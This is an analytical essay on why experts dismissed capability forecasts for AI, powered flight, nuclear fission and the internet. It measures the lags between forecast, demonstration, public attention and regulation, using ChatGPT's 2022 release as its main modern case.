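# Why AI capability forecasts were dismissed before sudden public attention, and when attention to risk began

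## What counts as dismissal, and how the timing of attention is measured

A capability forecast is a claim about what a technology will be able to do, with a date or a probability attached. For example, it might say that a computer will write a passable school essay by 2023, or that it has a one in ten chance of doing so by 2020. People have made such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, and for years most experts, commentators and officials discounted those that predicted rapid progress. Public attention then came in jumps. The best known followed the release of ChatGPT, a program that converses in typed text, by the American company OpenAI on 30 November 2022. Another came in September 2026.

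Many conclude from this history that people generally dismiss forecasts of a new technology until the public encounters the technology itself, and that nobody pays attention to its risks before then. One of these claims could be true without the other.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can learn and adapt across different tasks about as well as a person can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists in the field. A reader who quoted the sentence on the discussion site MetaFilter (2017) objected that people had been saying AI was ten years away since before the reader was born.

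On the second half, Yudkowsky disagreed with the general rule and was more pessimistic. He argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave the building. As the AI researcher Katja Grace restates his argument, which Grace (2021) examines at length, no future development in AI will make it possible to worry openly about AGI without embarrassment. The general rule is that a public encounter with the technology does make this possible. Lasting concern set off by ChatGPT would be evidence for the rule and against Yudkowsky, while mere curiosity would be evidence for his view.

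### Doubt and dismissal

People who dismiss a forecast may doubt that the capability will ever come, accept that it will come but doubt the date, or accept both but doubt that it is dangerous. All three doubts appeared in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. One reader thought AGI was possible in theory but far from certain, and pointed out that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasions. Another expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, but agreed that researchers could already do useful safety work. A third, who doubted the danger, asked what evidence there was that AI would overtake people suddenly and in all areas, when its successes so far were narrow and had taken heavy investment.

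Different facts answer different doubts about AI, so it matters which doubt a person holds. A working machine refutes the prediction that it would never be built and shows that a forecast of 2050 was wrong by some number of years. It does not refute the claim that the machine would be harmless, so the release of ChatGPT could not by itself settle any argument about danger.

Doubt about the date is mostly used as a reason for inaction, and Yudkowsky was mainly objecting to that use. The essay borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien ship due to arrive in thirty years, nobody would wait until year twenty-nine to think about it. Anyone who proposes to wait should at least have a schedule of what to start and when. The analogy assumes a ship that everyone can see, and sceptics about AGI deny that they have such clear evidence. Still, it shows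 that distance in time alone is a poor excuse for waiting.

Dismissal means rejecting a forecast as not worth acting on. Giving the forecast a low probability, and saying what that probability is, is something else. Scott Alexander worked through the difference in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), an essay about the first weeks of the coronavirus. On 20 February 2020 a group of superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, gave a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later. There were. They were badly out, but they had named a number, and a reader could do something with it. Newspapers that wrote about panic and alarmism had offered no number at all, and Alexander's complaint is that journalists never asked their experts for one. Suppose the honest figure was 10%. Preparing is then worthwhile if

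p × L > C,

where p is the probability of disaster, L the loss that preparation would avert and C the cost of preparing. With hundreds of thousands of lives in L, p can be quite small and the answer still yes.

By the same calculation, inaction is the right choice when p is tiny or C is ruinously large. Warnings can also fail to come true. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci passed on an official projection of a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, but about 30,000 occurred. Alexander declines to call this a failed prediction because Tufekci had said only that the worst might happen, and the alarm may have helped to contain the outbreak. That is fair to Tufekci, but it means the warning counts as right whether or not the disaster arrives, which makes it nearly impossible to score. The only way to avoid this problem is to state a probability.

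### Four dates and three intervals

Comparing one technology with another requires four dates: the first credible forecast of a capability, its first working demonstration, the start of wide attention, and the first binding government rule. Wide attention starts when large numbers of people outside the field take notice.

Warning time runs from the forecast to the demonstration, attention lag from the demonstration to wide attention, and policy lag from wide attention to the binding rule. If the general rule is right, the warning time goes unused, and concern about risk begins only at the end of the attention lag. An interval is negative when its events happen in reverse order. Policy lag is negative if a government legislates before the public pays wide attention, and attention lag is negative if the public gets excited about a machine that does not yet work.

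A convenient worked example is the technology behind ChatGPT, a large language model, which is a program that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Its makers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and then predicting another.

In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters. It was over 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). The more important change was that GPT-3 could often do a new task given only an instruction, or ten to a hundred examples typed in ahead of the question, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands of examples and further training. OpenAI's researchers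 tested it on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI systems. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples and 71.2% with several. The higher score matched or beat the best specially trained systems that, like GPT-3, couldn't look anything up. GPT-3 struggled with a set of problems about whether one statement follows from another, but it wrote news articles that people had difficulty telling from human ones.

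The attention lag runs from that demonstration to 30 November 2022. It is about two and a half years whether the demonstration is dated to May 2020, when the paper appeared, to June, when OpenAI offered the first outside access, or to July, when the *AI Index* says the system was unveiled. The policy lag runs from 30 November 2022 to the first rule that binds the makers of such systems.

The choice of capability matters far more than the choice of month. In 2016 Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach various milestones, and their median answer for writing a high-school history essay was 2023. Alexander, who graded the milestones afterwards in *Through a Glass Darkly*, called the job "hard and subjective" and dated the essay to exactly 2023. The 2016 forecast gave four years' warning if GPT-3 counts as the demonstration, and seven if the essay does. Using the essay also makes the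 attention lag slightly negative, because the public was already paying attention in late 2022. In a note to its *After the ChatGPT Moment*, the research group Epoch AI considers starting much earlier, since language models in the broad sense go back decades, but thinks it unreasonable to count from models before about 2020, which were much less useful. That seems right, because an attention lag should start from a capability that deserved attention.

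### Why the public came in November 2022

For much of those two and a half years, few people could use GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) released it in a private beta, for which developers had to request access, through an API that let their software send text to the model and get text back. The company said it could not foresee every use and wanted to be able to cut off abusers. It reviewed apps before they went live. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, when it said it had "tens of thousands of developers" on its platform.

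OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). Anyone could ask it questions and dispute its answers. Its model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training in early 2022. In January 2023, Tech Monitor reported OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying that the company had had the model for about ten months and had expected somebody else to build a chat product. The public's surprise puzzled Altman, who thought the improvement over GPT-3 "should have been predictable". In these remarks, he did not mention one reason why nobody else had built such a product. A general chatbot is about as open-ended as an application can be, and OpenAI's own review policy treated open-ended applications, in which a user can generate any amount of any text, as especially prone to misuse.

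Free access and the chat interface may not be the whole explanation, because the model had also improved. OpenAI had trained it on conversations written by people and on people's rankings of its answers. In the launch post, a trick question asks about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT, an older sibling model, answered as if this had happened and described how excited Columbus was, while ChatGPT replied that he had died in 1506. Nobody tested the GPT-3 of 2020 behind a free chat page, which would have separated these causes. The best evidence that the interface mattered is that from November 2021 developers could sign up immediately and try improved instruction-following models in a "Playground", but no surge of users followed.

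OpenAI did not expect so many users either. Altman announced ChatGPT as "an early demo", and Greg Brockman, the company's president, later told *Forbes* that none of the staff had been "that enamored by it" (both quoted in Willison, 2025). Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted in Willison (2023). They knew what the model could do but misjudged how many others would care. A forecaster can similarly be right about a technology and still have no idea when the public will notice it.

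ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, by Altman's account in Fortune (2025). GPT-3 had taken about 24 months to do the same, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records*. The famous figure of 100 million users in two months is an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS, which Hu (2023) reported for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. The analysts used data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, not a count by OpenAI. The same data showed about 13 million visitors a day in January 2023, more than double the December level. The evidence for later growth is stronger. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI economists and outside academics, found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

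A Pew Research Center survey in March 2023 found that 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had tried it, according to infoDOCKET's *A Majority of Americans Have Heard of ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 therefore marks only the start of wide attention, since about two in five American adults had not even heard of it four months later.

Specialists had begun to worry well before the public paid attention. In its June 2020 announcement, OpenAI listed harassment, spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns among the harmful uses it would shut down. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, describes teams that would continuously probe such models for bias, misuse and safety problems. GPT-3 is therefore a counterexample to the general rule if the rule means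 that nobody attends to risk until the public meets the technology. Whether the rule holds for the public and for governments remains open.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Lists of experts who scoffed at AI forecasts are poor statistical evidence because of selection bias, since they include only the dismissed forecasts that later came true. Epoch AI acknowledges a mild form of selection bias in a footnote to its estimate of how fast households adopt new technologies. The estimate covers only technologies that reached 70% of American homes, so it leaves out those that never became that common.

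Studying only the forecasts that came true can make experts' judgment look much worse than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts dismiss 100 forecasts and ten come true. A historian who collects only those ten will find that experts dismissed every one, and may conclude that experts judge forecasts badly, even though they were right about the other ninety. The historian has measured how often experts dismissed forecasts that came true. Someone assessing a new forecast needs to know how often dismissed forecasts come true, so the collection must also include forecasts that failed, such as repeated predictions that AI was ten years away.

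Case histories of other technologies suffer from this more than any other evidence, because people remember the forecasts that came true. They are still useful, because only a case history gives all four dates in order, together with the reasons people had at the time. A single case in which regulators acted before the public cared is also enough to disprove the claim that regulators act only after the public cares. But case histories can't show how often a pattern occurs, and lags from different eras aren't directly comparable. By Epoch AI's fitted trend, the time a successful technology took to reach 70% of American homes fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000, so a short attention lag in the 2020s may owe more to the internet than to AI. The written record of AI scepticism preserves arguments in sceptics' own words, but it over-represents confident sceptics, because a person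 who privately thought a forecast 30% likely had little reason to publish an article against it.

Scored forecasts come closest to eliminating selection bias, because the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers and failed forecasts stay on record. Someone must still judge when a milestone was reached, and a good record over five years is weak evidence for the accuracy of fifty-year forecasts. Psychological experiments, unlike archives, allow researchers to change one thing and see whether people heed a warning more or less. But it is hard to generalise from volunteers with a few minutes to decide to a ministry with several years.

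Polls, search counts and news counts can date a jump in attention to the month and sometimes to the day. They are less useful for distinguishing worry from curiosity, and many of ChatGPT's first million users presumably just wanted to see what it would write. Laws have exact dates, so the lag between attention and policy is easy to compute. It is also easy to read too much into, because a rule that follows a burst of attention may have been in draft for years before it. A bill that had stalled before the burst and passed soon after would be better evidence that attention led a government to act.

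## How experts rejected forecasts of powered flight and nuclear fission

Writers on AI who argue that experts cannot see a technology coming often cite the aeroplane and the atomic bomb, and Yudkowsky's 2017 essay uses both. Such writers usually tell each story in one line, in which an eminent man says the technology will never exist and it appears a few years later. Most of the quotations are real or nearly so, but these retellings leave out the experts' reasoning, some of which was good.

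### Flight before December 1903

Wilbur Wright, who built the first successful aeroplane with his brother Orville, is also the most quoted pessimist about powered flight. Sources disagree about how long he thought it would take. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, the companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says he predicted in 1901 that powered flight would take a thousand years. Time magazine repeats that figure, but Yudkowsky's earlier essay gave fifty years.

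Wilbur Wright predicted in 1901 that human flight was about fifty years away. *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*, from Today in Science History, quotes him admitting that he told Orville that year that "man would not fly for fifty years". *Not within a Thousand Years*, from Mississippi State University, prints another recollection, in which he says he predicted that "men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". He was 34 that summer, so the two predictions are roughly the same. All three versions of the remark are recollections, but these two are Wilbur's own, while the figure of a thousand years comes from Orville's later memory.

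He had a reason for it. The brothers' 1901 glider had just set a distance record of 389 feet, yet it lifted far less than their calculations said it should. They used the formula

lift = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the area of the wing, V the speed of the air over it, C a number for the wing's shape and angle, and k a constant for the density of air, known as Smeaton's coefficient. The Wrights suspected the lift measurements of the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal, though they knew that k might be wrong too. It was. The accepted value was about 0.005 (in pounds, square feet and miles per hour), and the brothers' own measurements later put it near 0.0033, so the formula had promised them half as much lift again as the air would supply. Wilbur had mistaken a bad number for a hard problem. The glider of 1902, built on better data, flew well.

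The *New York Times* published the editorial "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly" on 9 October 1903, two days after a machine designed by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River. As transcribed by a forum user named AernaLingus, the editorial calls the attempt a "ridiculous fiasco" and mockingly suggests that the pilot wore a cork jacket to keep warm at altitude. It gives its famous figure in the same tone. If a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to make them fit for flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in "from one million to ten million years". The companion site says that the newspaper "confidently asserted" a million. The editorial's contempt was sincere, but it offered the figure as mockery rather than as an estimate.

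The passage gives no argument for the joke's assumption that people design things a thousand times more slowly than nature does. It adds that somebody would first have to change the relation between weight and strength in materials. This was a real engineering worry, but ten weeks later the Wrights flew an airplane built mainly of spruce, cloth and wire.

Simon Newcomb, perhaps the most eminent American astronomer of the day, made a stronger argument in an article in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903. According to a newspaper summary, *The Prospects for Flying*, his central point was that when a flying machine is enlarged without changing its design, its weight grows as the cube of its length but its wing area grows only as the square. Doubling every dimension makes the machine eight times as heavy with only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load.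 A small model that flies therefore doesn't prove that a larger one will.

All of this is true, and aircraft designers still have to respect it. But the cube law shows only that there is a limit, not that the limit is below the weight of a machine with one man aboard. Designers can also change the design or fly faster. Lift grows with the square of speed, so twice the load needs only about 1.4 times the speed.

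In the same article, as Today in Science History quotes it, Newcomb also thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would see natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than a bird. He ruled out flight only with existing technology, writing in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science* that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could make a practical flying machine. Even this narrower claim was wrong, because spruce, cloth and petrol engines were all known, and the Wrights had been flying for more than two years when the book came out in 1906.

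Such opinions discouraged engineers from studying flight. In September 1901 the engineer Octave Chanute, who advised the Wrights, introduced Wilbur Wright's Chicago lecture, published as *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). Chanute said that engineers had until recently "fought shy of anything relating to aerial navigation", and that those who ventured into it faced odium.

### Why few people noticed until 1908

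On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers made four powered flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. By October 1905 their third machine could turn, circle, fly figures of eight and stay up for half an hour, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*. Hardly anyone outside Dayton, Ohio, where they lived, noticed.

Many Americans who heard that the Wright brothers had flown had read that this was impossible. *They Wouldn't Believe* describes acquaintances who avoided the subject when they met the brothers, because they were embarrassed to discuss anything so preposterous. Doubters thought Newcomb had proved that man could not fly, and saw no reason to listen to two bicycle makers who had never been to college. Others believed the report but missed its importance, because the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had already flown a powered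 balloon and laymen saw little difference between that and an airplane.

The Wright brothers wanted patents and a buyer, so they kept their work secret. According to The Henry Ford's *The Wrights*, this secrecy protected them from copycats but also added to the doubt. Wright (1905) reported in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that they took the machine apart on 7 November 1905. They did not fly again until 1908.

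In January 1906, *Scientific American* published the sceptical article that gives Historic Wings' *The Wright Aeroplane and its Fabled Performance* (2016) its title. The article argued that if the Wrights had made such long flights, American reporters would have found out about them. But the reporters had not gone to look, many of them presumably because they believed the scientists. In the same month, the French journal *L'Aérophile* found the Wrights' claims apparently confirmed after the reporter Robert Coquelle had travelled to Dayton and asked around, according to *Wilbur Wright in France 1908-09* (2017).

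Governments had also turned the brothers away, but the American army changed its mind before the public did. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute (1908) mentions that on 3 January 1908 he saw an advertisement by the army's Signal Corps for flying machines. Wilbur was still making predictions that month, although he later claimed, in the version of his confession on QuoteWise, that his mistake of 1901 had made him give them up altogether. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1908) predicted that governments would each spend "many times $200,000" on flying machines within fifteen years. Their spending in the First World War exceeded his forecast.

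*Scientific American* withdrew its doubts in May 1908, after test flights at Kitty Hawk listed in the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's chronology. The general public followed on 8 August, the date Smithsonian Magazine's *1908 The Year the Airplane Went Public* gives for Wilbur's first public flight, at a racecourse near Le Mans. According to the account on Dayton History Books, Ernest Archdeacon, a leading member of the French Aero Club, was explaining to people in the grandstand what was wrong with the machine's design just before take-off. Thousands came to the later flights, and by November Wilbur had to leave three quarters of his letters unanswered.

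Nearly three years later, in June 1911, Britain passed one of the first national laws on flying. The Aerial Navigation Act let the Home Secretary close areas to aircraft to protect people below. The United States Congress did not pass a general law on civil flying until 1926.

### Rutherford's moonshine

Forecasts of nuclear energy had a much longer history. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), which covers nuclear energy before and during 1939, traces them back to the discovery of radioactivity. By 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy was calling the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives". In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's great cities. That year Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the *New Zealand Herald* in an interview titled *Radio Activity* that this was a dream of the future.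 He explained that nobody had found a way to change the rate at which radioactive matter gives off its energy, and that even extreme heat and cold made no difference.

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Newspapers promised the end of manual labour. Rutherford replied on 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but accounts of his words differ. In the wording that Badash and colleagues quote, he called it moonshine to say that we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *The Times*, quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying of proton bombardment that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Another account has him doubting that commercial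 use would ever come. The Ashburton Guardian, which printed a cabled report under the heading *Splitting the Atom* (1933), said simply that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

His arithmetic was sound. When a proton splits a lithium nucleus, about 17 million electronvolts of energy come out. But only about one proton in a hundred million hits its target, and the machine has to accelerate all of them. At a million electronvolts each, the energy put in for every successful hit is

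100,000,000 × 1 million = 10¹⁴ electronvolts,

or roughly six million times what comes out. Better aim could improve this a great deal and still leave a loss.

Rutherford wrongly assumed that every reaction would need its own projectile from outside. If a reaction releases particles that set off further reactions, the energy used to start the first one hardly matters. If each split nucleus causes two more to split, then after 80 rounds of doubling the number is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

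Nobody in 1933 knew of a nucleus that would behave like this. Yudkowsky's essay describes Rutherford as dismissing energy from "atomic fission", but fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces, was unknown until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about lithium and protons, and he was right about those.

The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew atomic energy was more feasible than he admitted, and played it down to delay a terrible weapon. Some of Rutherford's remarks support this. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. But if he had been hiding his views, he would hardly have told a lecture audience in January 1936, as Badash and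 colleagues describe, that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities" if someone could produce them with little energy. He seems to have been unsure whether atomic energy was feasible, and irritated by newspapers.

### Szilard's idea and its missing element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in London, and it annoyed him. The neutron, discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. While crossing a street, Szilard realized that an element that gave out two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction, and that a large enough lump of it could be a bomb. He filed for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

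Rutherford did throw Szilard out, by Szilard's own account, but not over the neutron chain reaction, as the popular story has it. According to Badash and colleagues, Szilard took a two-stage scheme to Cambridge that used charged particles, and Rutherford knew from his own experiments that far too few of them would hit anything. The neutron version was incomplete, because Szilard did not know which element would work. He tried beryllium and then indium, and neither did. Parts of the patent also relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. A physicist in 1935 had reasonable grounds for declining to spend money on it.

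Szilard's concept failed often enough that he abandoned it, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent. That same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium where they had expected radium. Szilard cancelled his request by telegram on 26 January 1939. His earlier failures contradict the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*, which says that the concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942.

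Physicists had missed fission because forty years of experiments had only chipped small pieces off a nucleus, and they assumed that large pieces could not come off. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr heard about fission, he said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Three years earlier, he had told the Royal Danish Academy that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed.

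### Fermi's ten per cent

Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, had left Fascist Italy for Columbia University. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% confident a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The story comes from Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*.

Early in February 1939 Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to persuade Fermi to keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction would follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

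Unlike most sceptics, Fermi gave a number, and ten per cent was not a foolish estimate before anyone had looked for the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected them on 3 March, and Fermi detected them in his own experiment after borrowing a better neutron source. Measurements that spring in Paris and New York gave between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission (the true average is about 2.5). Describing Fermi as "90% confident that it was impossible" fairly inverts his ten per cent, but it makes a passing estimate sound like a settled view. It also relies on the memory of one person in the dispute.

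In February, Fermi drew the wrong conclusion from his estimate of a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction. He thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. A ten per cent chance was high enough to justify delaying publication for a few months when the danger was a German bomb. By March, Fermi had agreed to hold back the papers for a while.

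Other physicists were reassured that no natural chain reaction had destroyed the earth. In 1939 Otto Frisch, who with his aunt Lise Meitner had worked out what fission was, reasoned that uranium deposits could not exist if uranium sustained a chain reaction. Rutherford had made much the same argument to a friend years before, writing that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The argument assumes that uranium would have occurred naturally in the right arrangement, and that people would have noticed the reaction. Uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon did sustain chain reactions about two billion years ago, but the traces were not found until 1972, by French scientists.

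Bohr's objection was better. Only the rare isotope uranium-235, 0.7% of natural uranium, splits readily when slow neutrons strike it, and separating enough of it seemed preposterous. "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," he said in April 1939. He was nearly right about the effort, which cost the United States two billion dollars, but he had not considered that a country would make it.

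### Officials and the public

In 1939 governments learned from physicists that an atomic bomb might be possible at almost the same time as the public read about it in newspapers. On 22 April *Nature* published a report by Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. Within a week the German education ministry held a conference where officials decided to obtain all the uranium in the country. The conference's chairman, Abraham Esau, banned the export of uranium compounds. In London the physicist George Thomson thought there was an even chance that uranium could be used as a power source and a much smaller chance that it could be used as an explosive, but he judged that even a slim possibility needed investigating. On 26 April the minister responsible for co-ordinating defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain Belgian uranium.

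Meanwhile, newspapers were reporting all this to the public. "Vision earth rocked by isotope blast" was one headline after a physics meeting in Washington at the end of April, and in May the *New York Times* described a crater reaching halfway to Philadelphia. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. Contrary to common belief, the idea of an atomic bomb was therefore public before Hiroshima, although the bomb project was not.

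The American government moved more slowly. Fermi briefed navy and army officers in March 1939. Szilard remembered that nothing came of it, but the navy did offer $1,500 for research at the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which turned down the money and agreed to do the work anyway. Szilard then drafted the letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed on 2 August. It warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, "might very well destroy the whole port together with some surrounding territory", but added that such bombs might prove too heavy for aircraft. It asked for little more than a go-between to keep the government informed. Roosevelt heard about the letter on 11 October and appointed a committee, and early in 1940 the military provided $6,000. The committee was so slow to act that the letter might easily have led nowhere, although legend credits it with starting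 the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

Uranium research was close to stopping before a better calculation revived it. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, had felt that a bomb could not be made. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee at the University of Birmingham, had thought a chain reaction in ordinary uranium very unlikely and the separation of much uranium-235 improbable. He therefore felt free to publish a paper in June 1939 on critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction. In the spring of 1940 he and Frisch calculated how much separated uranium-235 a bomb would need. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum, as it became known, put the amount at a few kilograms rather than tons.

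A British committee code-named MAUD followed up the memorandum. Its members said they had begun with more scepticism than belief. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb with about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Their report finally persuaded governments, but that date was about a year and a half too early. Many earlier experts had made the opposite mistake of predicting that such advances would never happen.

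Szilard's campaign for secrecy collapsed in the spring of 1939, when Joliot's group published its first results anyway, but the war led American physicists to censor themselves by the middle of 1940. For the next five years, officials in Britain and the United States learned more and more about the bomb while the public learned almost nothing new. Wide public attention came suddenly on 6 August 1945.

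| | Powered flight | Atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| First credible forecast | May 1900 (Wilbur Wright's first letter to Chanute) | January 1939 (Szilard's warning to the banker Lewis Strauss) |
| First demonstration | 17 December 1903 | 16 July 1945 (test in New Mexico) |
| Wide attention | 8 August 1908 (Le Mans) | 6 August 1945 (Hiroshima) |
| First binding rule | June 1911 (British Aerial Navigation Act) | August 1946 (US Atomic Energy Act) |
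| Warning time | 3 years 7 months | 6 years 6 months |
| Attention lag | 4 years 8 months | 3 weeks |
| Policy lag | 2 years 10 months | 1 year |

The first row is the weakest and barely counts as a forecast, because Wilbur Wright wrote in his letter that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man" but gave no date or probability. Dating the bomb forecast from Szilard's 1933 idea of a chain reaction would extend the warning time to almost twelve years, but the idea was not very credible when no element was known that could sustain one. The attention lag again depends on which capability it is measured from. If measured from the first controlled chain reaction, which Fermi's team achieved in Chicago on 2 December 1942, the lag is two years and eight months, nearly all of it due to secrecy.

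Germany banned uranium exports in spring 1939. If that ban counts as the first binding rule, the policy lag for the bomb is negative by more than six years. But the ban only kept uranium in Germany, where the army had a nuclear research office by that summer, and did nothing to make it safer. Governments that took fission seriously before the public did were mostly afraid of one another, and they responded to the danger by trying to build the bomb first.

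## When regulators noticed the internet, gene splicing and cloning

Governments took an early interest in uranium, and eventually in aircraft, because they expected weapons from them. The internet, gene splicing and cloning came to regulators' attention in other ways. In the United States, Congress responded to the internet with a law aimed mainly at pornography. The inventors of gene splicing raised the alarm themselves. Cloning prompted a presidential order within nine days, but no federal law against it followed.

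### The internet before and after 1995

In April 1968 the American computer scientists J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor predicted that within a few years people would communicate better through a machine than face to face. They expected online communities to form around common interests rather than a common location. The following year researchers sent the first message over the Pentagon's experimental network, which the public could not use. The nearest thing to a first demonstration of the consumer internet came in August 1991, when the British computer scientist Tim Berners-Lee opened the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages, to outsiders.

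Some people who knew networks well still thought the popular claims about the internet were hype. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker, published "The Internet? Bah!" in *Newsweek* on 27 February 1995. He answered "Uh, sure" to the forecast that people would soon buy books and newspapers online (quoted in Poynter, 2015), and Amazon opened its online bookshop that July.

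The column, reprinted in Wondermark's *True Stuff*, also mocked forecasts of telecommuting, interactive libraries and electronic town meetings. Stoll doubted them because he found the internet to be an "ocean of unedited data" with no editors or critics to sort it. That was a fair description in 1995, but he treated the problem as permanent, and better search engines greatly reduced it within a few years. He was sometimes right about timing, since people did not work from home on a large scale until the pandemic of 2020.

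Stoll may also have been judging an older internet. WJC (2018), in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions*, points out that Stoll's 1995 book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, contained little about the web. Easy-to-use browsers, better search engines and the highly successful share sale of Netscape, which made the leading browser, were bringing the web to the public just as the book came out.

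Stoll was a better judge of risk. In a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of early internet predictions, he doubted that managers would ever connect their main computers to the internet, and said that a company that did so would open itself up to "all sorts of critters". Managers did connect them, and the security problems he warned about followed.

Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers in an office, made a bolder forecast in his *InfoWorld* column of 4 December 1995. He predicted that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". One of his eleven reasons, also in the collection at Elon University, was that the network already suffered from overloads and could not pay for its own growth. Customers paid a flat rate, so heavier use raised the owners' costs but not their income. The weakness in this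 argument is that growth also brought new customers and many eager investors, whose money paid for new capacity.

Metcalfe had at least named a year, so everyone could see that he was wrong. In April 1997 he ate the column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference, according to *Eating My Collapse Column*, his message to a mailing list of network engineers (Metcalfe, 1997). Bradner (1997) had replied in *Was Bob a year too early?* that the internet is a collection of separate service providers, any of which might fail without bringing down the whole. Metcalfe later decided that he had been almost right. He told the South China Morning Post, in *Ethernet pioneer admits to gigalapse*, that he had predicted the internet would slow down and break down occasionally, although he had originally written that it would "catastrophically collapse".

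Public attention to the internet came well before heavy use. In 1996, one user in five went online daily, and Americans averaged under half an hour a month online, according to Mary Graw Leary (2025), a law professor who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee. About half of American adults were online by 2000.

### A law about indecency

In February 1995, the month of Stoll's column, Senator James Exon of Nebraska introduced the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to knowingly send or show obscene or indecent material to minors online. Exon felt so strongly about the subject that he read a prayer into the Senate record before the debate (Cox, 2020). Congress was already rewriting its sixty-year-old law on telephones and broadcasting, and according to the digital-rights group EFF, it added Exon's bill to that much larger bill. President Bill Clinton signed the combined bill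 on 8 February 1996.

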